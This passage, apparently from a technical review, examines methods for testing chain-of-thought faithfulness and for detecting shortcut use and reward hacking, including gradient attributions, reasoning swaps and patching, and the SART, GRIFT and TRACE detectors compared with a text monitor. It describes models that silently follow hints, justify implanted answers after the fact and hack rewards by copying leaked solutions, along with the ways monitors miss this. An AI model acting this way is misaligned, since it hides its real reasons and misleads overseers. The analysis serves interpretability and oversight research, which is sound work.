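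Nor does the proportion directly predict what would happen if someone intervened on the reasoning. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* makes this point about medicine, where an indirect effect of 50% doesn't mean that blocking the intermediate variable would prevent half of the cases. For that question, some researchers report the proportion eliminated:

proportion eliminated = (total effect − controlled direct effect) / total effect

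If an overseer replaced the model's reasoning with the correct calculation, the controlled direct effect would be 0.08 and the proportion eliminated would be 91%. If the overseer instead inserted the reasoning that leads to 42, the proportion eliminated would be 62%. So even this more practical measure requires choosing which reasoning to insert.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

One might hope that a more sophisticated attribution method would avoid these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a popular group of methods cannot do so in general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

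- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as a blank input.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

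The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution scores and has to decide, for example, whether the output would rise or stay the same if one input moved within a certain distance of its present value. In the worst case over all models considered, the rate of correct positives and the rate of correct negatives add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same limit applies to any other such pair of possibilities.

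With a single input whose baseline is 0 and real value is 1, completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). The score therefore depends on the function's values at the two ends and not on its slope at 1. A function that has leveled off by 1, one that is still rising there, and one that has overshot and is falling can all have the same score.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. Second, the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified near the present input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition, while for a linear model most methods give the right answer. Because the theorem is about the worst case in a class, it doesn't show that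 the scores are wrong for any particular trained model.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, gradient norms or gradient shares, because none of them satisfy completeness. Gradient shares, for example, add up to 1 instead of to a difference in outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether a sufficiently small change in an input has a noticeable effect relative to the size of the change. Integrated gradients can fail at this. In the saturation example, the gradient is zero because a tiny change in the hint has no effect, while integrated gradients are large because removing the hint has a large effect.

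The guarantee doesn't fully apply to shares, because it depends on the actual size of the gradient. A share of 50% could come from a gradient of 0.5 or of 0.00000004, as in the redundancy example. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger changes, such as replacing 42 with 57.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted which way the output moved and whether it was sensitive to the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients did much better than chance on some of the tables, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect the table models were simple enough that the local slope stayed informative further from the original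 input. Language models are far from simple, but the experiments didn't include any.

Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They assume that the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. To detect whether it changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, they try n random values and look for any effect. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

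1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries on one input find the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. Replacing the professor's guess is a much smaller problem than exploring an embedding of 2,000 numbers, because only real tokens matter. A researcher could try a few dozen other guesses with one forward pass each.

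### Ranking models with a local measure

A measure doesn't have to give the correct size of a causal effect to rank models by it. In the linear example, the direct part of the total effect can be written as

d / (d + ab) = 1 / (1 + a · b/d)

and the prompt share as 1 / (1 + b/d). Both fall when b/d rises. So if a stays the same, the share ranks models correctly even though its values are wrong. This is most plausible for checkpoints from one training run that answer the same prompts, since they are likely to resemble one another in other respects.

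If a also changes, the prompt share and the direct part can rank two checkpoints in opposite orders. For example, the first checkpoint might have a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and d = 0.3, and the second the same b but d = 0.2. The prompt share falls from 25% to 18%. If a stays at 0.5, the direct part also falls, from 40% to 31%. But if a drops to 0.1, because the guess has less effect on what the model writes, the direct part rises to 69%.

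In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a change in *a* probably didn't cause such a reversal. Their modified training methods made the model write the hint's value more often. This suggests that the prompt drove the reasoning more strongly, although some of those mentions may have been correct calculations. A higher *a* lowers the direct part further, so it would reinforce the fall in the prompt share.

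Saturation could still distort a comparison of checkpoints, because a model that learns to follow hints more firmly might lose its gradient at the hint. But when Jia and colleagues replaced the hint's value in the prompt or in the reasoning, the results broadly agreed with the gradient shares. The ordinarily trained model's answer depended more on the prompt's value relative to the reasoning's, and that model also had the higher prompt share. Saturation evidently wasn't strong enough to reverse the order, at least in that experiment.

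A statistically significant difference shows that two models score differently on a measure, but not that the measure reflects faithfulness. In the comparison of two models on GPQA, all of Jia and colleagues' measures separated the models significantly, including the KL measure of necessity, which put them in the wrong order. The best way to support a ranking is to change the text for a sample of the same responses and check that the order stays the same.

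Local scores can also help researchers choose which tokens to replace. One backward pass scores every token, including shortcuts that nobody suspected, and a researcher could then replace only the 20 highest-scoring prompt tokens. With five replacements each, that takes 100 forward passes, while replacing every token in a long prompt would take thousands. A saturated hint could be missing from the top 20, so it would make sense to replace a few low-scoring tokens too, especially numbers and names that also appear in the answer.

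## What do interventions on the reasoning show?

In an intervention, researchers make a change and measure its effect on the answer, so they don't have to assume that a large change works like a small one. They have moved reasoning from one prompt to another, damaged single steps, overwritten hidden states and trained models to memorise wrong answers. These tests hold different things fixed, so the same answer can seem to depend on its reasoning in one test but not in another.

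### Moving the reasoning to another prompt

To estimate how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava had models answer each question with and without the hint, then exchanged the two chains of thought. Let x be the original question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c and cₕ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Their estimates of Pearl's natural effects are

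natural direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

natural indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The model recomputes its hidden states each time, so the indirect effect includes only what the hint does through the words of the reasoning.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for every small model and dataset, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect generally dominated when metadata in the prompt contained the answer, but the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava think metadata reveals the answer so plainly that the model mostly uses its reasoning to justify that answer afterwards.

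In one example, the model was asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it wrote that the path must be complete and answered "closed". When the metadata contained a hint that the answer was "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed, and therefore open. A reader would find this argument weak but would see no mention of the metadata in it.

Larger models gave less uniform results. For Llama 3.3 70B, the indirect effect was positive with all three hints. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, it was negative with the metadata hint. When placed under the original question, the reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely, even though the model had given that answer. In these cases the hint seems to have outweighed the reasoning.

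A positive indirect effect can come from removing the old reasoning, so it doesn't show that the new reasoning argues for the hinted answer. Suppose the model calculates 252 and 36 without the professor's guess, which leaves the hinted answer, 42, with a probability of 0.02. If replacing that calculation with any vague text would raise the probability to 0.20, then 0.18 of the indirect effect comes from losing the calculation. That 0.18 is still an effect of the hint, because the hint made the model stop calculating. Repeating the exchange with neutral text would show how much of the effect comes from the new reasoning's content.

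The estimates for Llama 3 8B deserve particular caution. Its indirect effect exceeded its direct effect on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA, but most of its chains of thought on these datasets were empty or contained only repeated end markers. Among the chains where the model followed the professor without mentioning him, only 24 of 175 on OpenbookQA and 16 of 150 on StrategyQA contained usable text. Zaman and Srivastava excluded empty and repetitive chains from the analysis for the black squares. If they did the same here, these two estimates rest on very few examples.

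They also used a single chain of thought per prompt, which the model wrote by always choosing the most likely next token. Another chain might have been quite different. When they sampled many chains from Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 acknowledged the professor was close to 90%.

### Removing the reasoning while the hint stays

Zaman and Srivastava also ran a simpler test on the chains that didn't mention the hint. They left the hint in the prompt, replaced the whole chain with "...", and checked whether the answer changed. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the answer changed in 531 of 1,181 cases on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and in 34 of 233 on OpenbookQA. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, it changed in none of 83.

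The indirect effect for the same model, dataset and hint was clearly above zero, although the last result alone would suggest that the reasoning had no influence. The two results are compatible because the dots, like Jia and colleagues' mask on the reasoning, leave the hint in place for the model to use.

A third test changes the model's weights by training it to give one reasoning step a lower probability. The model then answers without any chain of thought. If doing this to at least one step changes the answer, the whole chain counts as faithful. This checks whether the model's stored knowledge links the step to the answer. It can't show whether the model read the step, because the step's text is absent when the model answers.

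The result also depends heavily on how strongly one trains. Zaman and Srivastava tried several learning rates on Gemma 3 4B before the main experiment, using questions without hints. These are some of the results for ARC-Easy:

| Learning rate | Fall in the step's probability | Answers to other questions that stayed the same | Chains that counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.8% | 100% | 3.3% |
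| 0.000005 | 26.9% | 96.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.00001 | 48.1% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| 0.00005 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 100% |

They chose the most effective rate that left at least 95% of the other answers unchanged, which is the one in the second row. Doubling that rate triples the proportion of faithful chains. The threshold is sensible, but the percentage depends as much on the strength of the training as on the reasoning.

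### Corrupting a single step

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether some reasoning steps matter more than others. They used 100 problems from each of three tasks: school maths (GSM8K), logic puzzles about invented categories (PrOntoQA), and matching brackets. For each problem, they kept the question and earlier steps, changed one step (for example, from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32"), and deleted everything after it.

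They measured the margin M, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. For answers of several tokens, they used only the first. The score for a step is

score = 100 · (M before − M after) / |M before|

A fall in the margin from 4 to 1 gives a score of 75, a fall from 4 to −1 gives 125, and a rise from 4 to 6 gives −50. Ye and colleagues first divide each margin by a constant that reflects how widely the model's logits spread, to make models comparable. But the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so it cancels, and only the division by the original margin affects the result.

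| Model | School maths | Logic puzzles | Accuracy on the logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 20.6 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | −52.5 | 99% |

(The paper gives two different sets of scores for the bracket task.)

All three models depended heavily on their reasoning in the maths problems. On the logic puzzles, Gemma became more confident of the correct answer when its reasoning was wrong and incomplete. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma already had its answer and that the reasoning was a distraction. But Gemma's score of −52.5 also shows that the reasoning affects the answer considerably, though unhelpfully. A gradient norm has no sign, so the reasoning share could be just as high for Gemma as for a model that benefits from its reasoning.

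The wording of the corrupted steps is another possible explanation. One of the published examples changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The answers to these puzzles are "True" or "False", and a negative sentence might make a model more likely to answer "False" regardless of the logic. Confidence would then rise whenever "False" was correct.

Ye and colleagues call the position with the highest average score the reasoning horizon. They place it at 70–85% of the chain and suggest that one could cut the steps after it. Their own figures vary more than this:

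| Task | Number of steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The peak lies between 63% and 100% of the way through the reasoning. For two models on the logic puzzles, it is the final step, so there are no later steps to cut.

The design also makes it hard to tell why a step matters. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model doesn't rely on a step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient. A high score is also ambiguous, because they delete everything after the corrupted step. The wrong number then becomes the last one before the answer, and small models tend to copy that number. An error near the end may do more damage simply because it looks like a final result.

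A researcher can test a reasoning step by replacing it with an error and keeping the rest of the chain. But if the step's correct result was 30 and the next line reads "30 − 3 = 27", the model can recover the correct value from that line. The researcher could instead let the model continue from the error, which would measure the step's effect on the later reasoning as well as on the answer.

### How the stated result reaches the answer

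Patching hidden states can show where in the network the answer picks up information from the reasoning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, did this with three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that they learned from R1's written solutions. The method works with pairs of questions:

1. Ask how many sides a pentagon has, with 5 and 6 as the options, and ask the same about a hexagon. Let the model reason and answer both times.
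2. Rewrite the end of the reasoning and the end of the answer in a fixed form, and pad the texts so that matching tokens have the same positions.
3. Run the model on the hexagon text, but at one layer replace the hidden state of one token with the state from the pentagon text.
4. Measure how far the logits move from 6 towards 5.

If d is the logit of 5 minus the logit of 6, the effect is

shift = (d after patching − d for the hexagon) / (d for the pentagon − d for the hexagon)

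A shift of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model behaves as it did for the pentagon. In Zhang and colleagues' detailed example, patching the token that states the answer in the reasoning gave a shift of up to about 0.5. They describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but if d is 6 for the pentagon and −6 for the hexagon, a shift of 0.5 brings it to 0, a tie. That is still a large effect for one token, since the question and the rest of the reasoning still favour the answer 6.

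Patching the reasoning token worked in the earlier layers but stopped working in the middle ones, around the depth where patching the token just before the answer began to work. The information had evidently moved from the reasoning token to the later one. This pattern held across the test pairs, which numbered at most 59, 67 and 22 for the three models.

The experiment shows that the model uses a result stated in its reasoning when it answers, but not that it uses the steps leading to that result. Zhang and colleagues patched tokens only in the closing phrase. The effect was stronger when this phrase used the same formatting tag as the final answer. They attribute this difference to a known copying mechanism, in which a model that has seen "a b … a" tends to continue with "b". A model that wrote nonsense and ended with "5" could show the same effect.

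In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues suppressed the reasoning by inserting a remark that the model had finished thinking. On competition maths problems, R1-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 77.5%, and the two Qwen models' accuracy fell by about 9 and 11 points. These drops may understate how much written reasoning helps, because the models were still prompted to reason step by step and could write out steps in the answer itself. They also left out responses that ran past a length limit, which probably removed many of the hardest problems.

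### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use patching to give each model a single score, the CoT Mediation Index. They run the model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without, each followed by the correct answer. They then copy hidden states from the second run into the first, one layer at a time:

1. Patch all the reasoning positions and record how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops.
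2. Patch an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning and record the drop. Repeat this several times and take the average as a control.
3. Subtract the control and divide by the total:

index = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

If the drops are 0.30 and 0.10, the index is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.5. The control is needed because almost any patch disturbs a network to some extent. An increase in probability counts as a drop of zero. The index is also zero if the two drops total less than 0.0001, and the denominator is never smaller than 0.001. Above these limits the index, like gradient shares, does not reflect the size of the effect, so drops of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.5.

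The results below come from 20 yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA. The last column follows from the percentages of active layers that Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report.

| Model | Average index | Cases with an index above zero (20 questions × number of layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 81 of 640 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 46 of 560 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 6 of 800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 1 of 720 |
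| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0 of 720 |

(The paper also prints identical rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, down to the number of layers, so at least one of them is probably a mistake.)

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that phi-4 scores much lower than Phi-4-mini-reasoning although it is nearly four times as large. They attribute this to the smaller model's training for reasoning. The last column shows that the averages depend mostly on how often the index is above zero. When the index is above zero, it averages about 0.87 for phi-4 and 0.65 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The value for Qwen3-8B comes from one layer on one question.

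Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that even a score of zero does not necessarily mean that a model bypasses its reasoning. Attention may already have carried the relevant information to other positions by the layer they patch, as Zhang and colleagues observed in the middle layers of their models. Patching the reasoning positions after that point does not change the answer, even though the model used the reasoning to produce it.

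This can't fully explain Qwen3-4B, whose index is zero in every layer, including the earliest. The control could explain it, because random positions outside the reasoning include the question, and patching the question may do more damage than patching the reasoning. If patching the reasoning causes a drop of 0.30 and patching the control positions causes a drop of 0.35, the index is zero although the reasoning clearly matters.

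A more serious problem is that the models did not write the reasoning in these prompts. It consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." The index therefore measures whether a model uses background material supplied to it. The prompts for a second dataset, TruthfulQA, included that sentence but no reasoning, so the near-zero scores there are not evidence that the models bypass their reasoning, a possibility that Sathyanarayanan and colleagues raise.

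The third dataset is more informative because its prompts included worked solutions to school maths problems. For DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, the index ranged from 0 to 0.87 over 20 problems and was exactly zero for five of them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the solution when it is unsure of the answer. The data fit this only loosely, since the index was also zero for the problem with the second-lowest initial confidence.

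### Reasoning against a memorised answer

A model can also answer from memory rather than from its reasoning. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of both on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They disturbed the reasoning by adding a sentence at its end, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and disturbed the memory by fine-tuning the model to associate the question with a particular wrong answer. They then did both at once, using a different wrong answer for each.

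Both changes altered some answers in every model. These are the results of the combined test for R1-Llama-8B, before and after three kinds of further training:

| Further training | Followed the added sentence | Gave the memorised answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 24.1% |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 39.2% | 31.1% | 29.7% |
| GRPO | 25.9% | 26.2% | 47.9% |
| GRPO with unlearning of memorised answers | 19.7% | 23.4% | 56.9% |

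Wang and colleagues count a model as more driven by reasoning when it follows the added sentence less often, because it sticks to its original steps. Jia and colleagues' necessity condition suggests the opposite, since an answer that changes with the text of the reasoning depends on that text. They conflict because the edited reasoning contains both the original steps and an added sentence that contradicts them and has the advantage of coming last. If a model calculates 36, reads that an expert suggests 42 and answers 36, it may have followed its calculation or ignored the reasoning.

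The memory test measures the total effect of the implanted memory, part of which may pass through the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues take the memorised answer as evidence of direct retrieval, whatever the reasoning contains. But the fine-tuned model writes new reasoning, which may itself lead to the wrong answer. In one example, the original model places the Krebs cycle in the mitochondrial matrix, while the fine-tuned model writes a long argument for the intermembrane space and then gives that answer. Distilled models wrote such justifications for the implanted answer more often than models trained with reinforcement learning.

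A gradient share would miss such a memory because it lies in the weights, like the learned preference for option C.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the attention heads involved. They trained a classifier on each head's output to predict whether the fine-tuning had changed the answer, and selected the top 5% of heads in R1-Llama-8B. Information in a network doesn't necessarily affect its answers. Ye and colleagues, for example, could read the depth of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, although Gemma solved none of the bracket problems. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the heads they had selected:

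| Patch | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations into the fine-tuned model: original answer returns | 87.2% | 5.3% |
| Fine-tuned activations into the original model: wrong answer appears | 89.5% | 2.1% |

This is strong evidence that these heads affect the answer, and the comparison with random heads rules out general disruption as the cause. Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads control the choice between reasoning and retrieval. A simpler possibility is that they carry the answer itself. If the patched activations encode "B", the model will answer "B" whether that letter came from reasoning or retrieval. Patching the heads on questions with other answers could distinguish the two explanations, because the patch should still work if the heads control the choice, but not if they carry "B". Most of the informative heads were in layers 12 to 16, within the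 range where Zhang and colleagues found the same model's heads that attend most to the reasoning.

### Does the test change what it measures?

A common objection to all these tests is that they put the model in situations it would never meet. Models seldom write half a calculation and stop, or quote an unnamed expert at the end of their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tried to limit the problem by rejecting corrupted steps that changed the length by more than two tokens or raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, too far. They allowed perplexity to rise by at most half for maths, and to at most 3.5 times its original value for the other two tasks. But a corrupted step has to contain an error, and a model that has learned to check its work may react to that error. If it corrects 84 × 3 = 294, the answer stays at 36 and the step looks unimportant, although the model may have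 relied on that step in its original run.

Patched hidden states can be more unusual for a model than edited text because they combine activations from two separate runs. Zhang and colleagues carefully matched token positions across the runs. In the CoT Mediation Index, the prompt without reasoning is much shorter than the one with it, so the same position may hold an unrelated token or none at all. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that patching can damage a model in ways unrelated to reasoning, and that their control may not fully account for this damage.

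An intervention may also create or activate the mechanism it is supposed to detect. Fine-tuning a model on a wrong answer gives it a memory it didn't have before, so the test can show that memory is able to override reasoning, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. When a patch disables one route, later layers may compensate through another that the model doesn't normally need, which makes the disabled route look less important than it was.

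Gradients use the response exactly as the model wrote it, but they still have the underlying problem, because the tiny change they describe leads to an embedding that belongs to no real token. The best protection is to use several interventions with different side effects. If changing the professor's guess, moving the reasoning and patching the hidden states all indicate the same path, damage from any one method is unlikely to explain the result.

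### Cost and access compared with gradients

Some interventions are cheap, and some don't require the model's weights:

| Test | What it requires | Work for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient shares | Weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Exchanging reasoning between two prompts | Control over the reasoning text, answer probabilities | 2 written responses, 3 forward passes |
| Corrupting five different steps | Control over the reasoning text, answer logits | 6 forward passes |
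| CoT Mediation Index, 32 layers, 8 controls per layer | Weights | 2 ordinary and 288 patched forward passes |
| Unlearning reasoning steps | Weights | A separate round of training for each step |

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis finished within a few minutes on one graphics card. Their unlearning tests took from several hours to several days, and their slowest experiment ran for more than a week.

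Outsiders can swap or corrupt a model's reasoning if the company lets users supply the beginning of a response. If the company doesn't reveal the probabilities of answers, outsiders can estimate them by sampling answers and counting, but detecting small effects takes many samples. When the true probability is near 50%, a difference of 5 percentage points reaches two standard errors only with about 800 samples per condition.

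Interventions on text also need a suspect, which gradients can help to find. How well the two agree on individual answers is a separate question. None of these five studies computed gradient shares, and when Jia and colleagues compared their shares with changes to the hint, they compared averages for whole models. Zaman and Srivastava's design would suit a finer comparison. The effect to compare with the gradient at the hint is the controlled direct effect with the model's own reasoning, cₕ, held fixed:

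p(xₕ, cₕ) − p(x, cₕ)

The first term is the probability of the model's answer to the hinted question, and the second is already part of their indirect effect. One backward pass per response would then show whether the answers with the highest prompt shares also lose the most probability when the hint is removed.

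## Can gradients on the model's weights detect shortcut use?

Gradient shares come from the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the embeddings of earlier tokens. Training uses the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's weights, which shows how learning from a text would change the model. Two methods from spring 2026 use these weight gradients to look for shortcuts. SART screens training examples, and GRIFT screens responses that a model writes during reinforcement learning.

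The two kinds of gradient can disagree. Suppose the gap m between the logits of 42 and 36 is

m = w₁h + w₂r

where h is the strength of the hint, r is the reasoning's support for 42, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's weights. The derivative of m with respect to h is w₁, while the derivative with respect to w₁ is h. If h and r are both 1, two very different models compare as follows:

| What the model uses | w₁, w₂ | Hint's share of the input gradient | Weight gradient of m |
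|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hint | 2, 0 | 100% | (1, 1) |
| Only the reasoning | 0, 2 | 0% | (1, 1) |

The input gradient separates the models completely, but the weight gradient is identical across the models because here it depends only on what the text contains. In a deep network, a layer's weight gradient also depends on the layers above and below it, so it can carry information about what the model used. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

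Earlier work gave some reason to think that weight gradients could detect shortcut use. *What Happened in LLMs Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (2024) found that training without a chain of thought produced larger weight gradients, which also varied more between layers. With detailed reasoning, the gradients helped distinguish correct responses from irrelevant ones. Merely lengthening responses in tasks that teach facts did not have the same effect.

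### Screening training examples with SART

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, introduce SART, short for Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training. It requires a validation set whose examples reward the intended reasoning. For each training example, it computes two quantities:

A = cosine similarity between the example's weight gradient and the validation set's

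R = (summed gradient norms of the answer tokens) / (summed gradient norms of the answer and reasoning tokens)

A is low when learning from the example would not help on the validation set. R is high when the answer tokens account for most of the gradient. The two combine into

ShortcutScore = α · max(0, τ_A − A) + β · max(0, R − τ_R)

Cao and colleagues set α and β to 1, τ_A to 0.3 and τ_R to 0.5, and multiply each example's loss by exp(−3 · ShortcutScore). An example with A = 0.1 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its loss is weighted 22% as much as that of an example with a score of zero.

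R resembles a gradient share, but a reasoning token's score in R measures how strongly learning to predict that token would change the weights, so R doesn't show whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

SART also changes the direction of some gradients. If A is below 0.3, it replaces the example's gradient g with

g′ = g − γ · (g · v / ‖v‖²) · v

where v is the validation gradient. With γ = 1, as in the main experiments, this removes everything that lies along v. Suppose v = (1, 0) and g = (−0.2, 0.98). The result is (0, 0.98), and the part of the update that would have hurt validation performance is gone. But g = (0.2, 0.98) also gives (0, 0.98), and there the projection has removed the part that would have helped. Cao and colleagues report that the gradients of shortcut examples tend to point against v, where the projection makes sense. Applying it only when A is negative would avoid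 the problem.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the trusted part of an update by projecting gradients onto a subspace taken from a clean reference. It reports that this substantially delays reward hacking.

When R exceeds 0.5, SART also halves the answer tokens' contribution to the gradient.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with only 3.2 million parameters and three artificial yes-or-no tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. The other two imitated financial compliance and causal inference. In each task, 70% of the 2,000 training examples followed the shortcut rule, while the 500 validation examples all followed the true one. These are averages over the three tasks:

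| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 19.4% | – |
| Removing examples the model is confident about | 74.7% | 54.6% | 0.69 |
| Removing examples with a harmful estimated influence | 76.0% | 47.7% | – |
| SART, reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% | 0.85 |
| SART, changed gradients only | 73.5% | 40.5% | 0.82 |
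| SART, complete | 92.5% | 87.9% | 0.64 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of flagged examples that are shortcuts) and recall (the fraction of shortcuts that the method flags). The complete method produced by far the best model but was the worst at detecting shortcuts. If the 70% are the examples the method should find, flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.82.

The improvement evidently doesn't come from accurate detection. Part of it may come from the 500-example validation set, which repeatedly gives SART information about the true rule. The obvious comparison would be to add those examples to the training data, but none of the eleven baselines does this.

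The experiments also provide little evidence about R, because Cao and colleagues don't describe any written reasoning in these tasks. If the model output only a label, R was 1 for every example and couldn't distinguish between them.

### A shortcut or a surprising answer?

A large answer-token gradient may just mean that the model gave the answer a low probability. Yang and colleagues found that the weight gradient for a token with probability p is roughly proportional to 1 − p. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) similarly reports that, within one response, the gradient of a token's log-probability grows with the entropy of the model's prediction, almost in proportion when the model is nearly certain.

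Suppose a training example contains general remarks about multiplication followed by the professor's 42. A model that hasn't learned to copy the professor might give 42 a probability of 0.05, so the factor 1 − p is 0.95. SART would correctly treat this answer as a possible shortcut. But the factor would be just as large if a correct calculation ended in "thirty-six" and the model gave most of the probability to digits.

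Once the model has learned to copy the professor, it might give 42 a probability of 0.99. The factor then falls to 0.01, even though the model now depends on the shortcut. R could therefore detect shortcuts the model hasn't learned yet but miss those it has. That may be acceptable for screening training data, but it's a serious flaw in a test of a finished model.

R also depends on the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. If each token's norm were exactly 1 − p, the norms of 100 reasoning tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, would add up to 10. A one-token answer could add at most 1, so R could not exceed about 9%, far below SART's threshold of 50%.

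In reinforcement learning, the size of an update also depends on the reward. Lv and colleagues show that tokens with similar entropy can have very different gradients if they belong to responses with different rewards. GRIFT avoids this dependence on reward by differentiating the ordinary loss and discarding the gradient's length.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from a batch of responses by one model. GRIFT then works as follows:

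1. Choose the five layers that change the hidden states most, judged by the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the previous layer's.
2. Add a LoRA adapter to each of these layers. An adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts a larger weight matrix.
3. Compute the loss of the whole response, reasoning included, and differentiate it with respect to the adapters only.
4. Multiply this gradient by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. Scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
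5. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups points around two centres.
6. Inspect the 16 responses nearest each centre, and label the cluster with more honest-looking responses as non-hacking.

If d₊ and d₋ are a fingerprint's squared distances from the non-hacking and hacking centres, then

hacking score = exp(−d₋) / (exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋))

For d₊ = 1.0 and d₋ = 0.4, the score is 0.65. Scaling the fingerprint removes the effect of its size, but tokens the model was uncertain about can still dominate its direction, because the gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the response.

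GPT-5.3 served as the inspector in place of a human. It wasn't told what the shortcut was, but it chose the right cluster at every checkpoint reported for maths and code. Its judgements of individual responses were less reliable. On code, it labelled as honest 94–100% of the responses it inspected in the non-hacking cluster, but only 55–59% of that cluster was honest according to the ground-truth test.

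### Comparison with TRACE and a text monitor

GRIFT's main competitor is TRACE. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compute it in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by cutting off a chain of thought at several points, making the model answer immediately, and recording the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. The area is large for a model that copies a leaked answer, because it can earn the reward almost from the start, while a model that needs its calculation earns the reward only near the end. They flag a response if its score exceeds the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

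Wang, Pham and colleagues adopted two of the TRACE paper's settings, in which the prompt leaks the solution. In maths, the leak is disguised as a problem number. They added AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions without any hint, where a model can earn rewards by guessing. The text monitor was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, or 32 billion for code. The approximate F1 scores were:

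| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Code | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Maths, early in training | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

AR-LSAT is a difficult test for TRACE. Wang, Joshi and colleagues note that TRACE suits tasks that require reasoning to reach the answer, and that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their reasoning. A model that can guess the answer letter early will get a high TRACE score whether or not it then reasons soundly.

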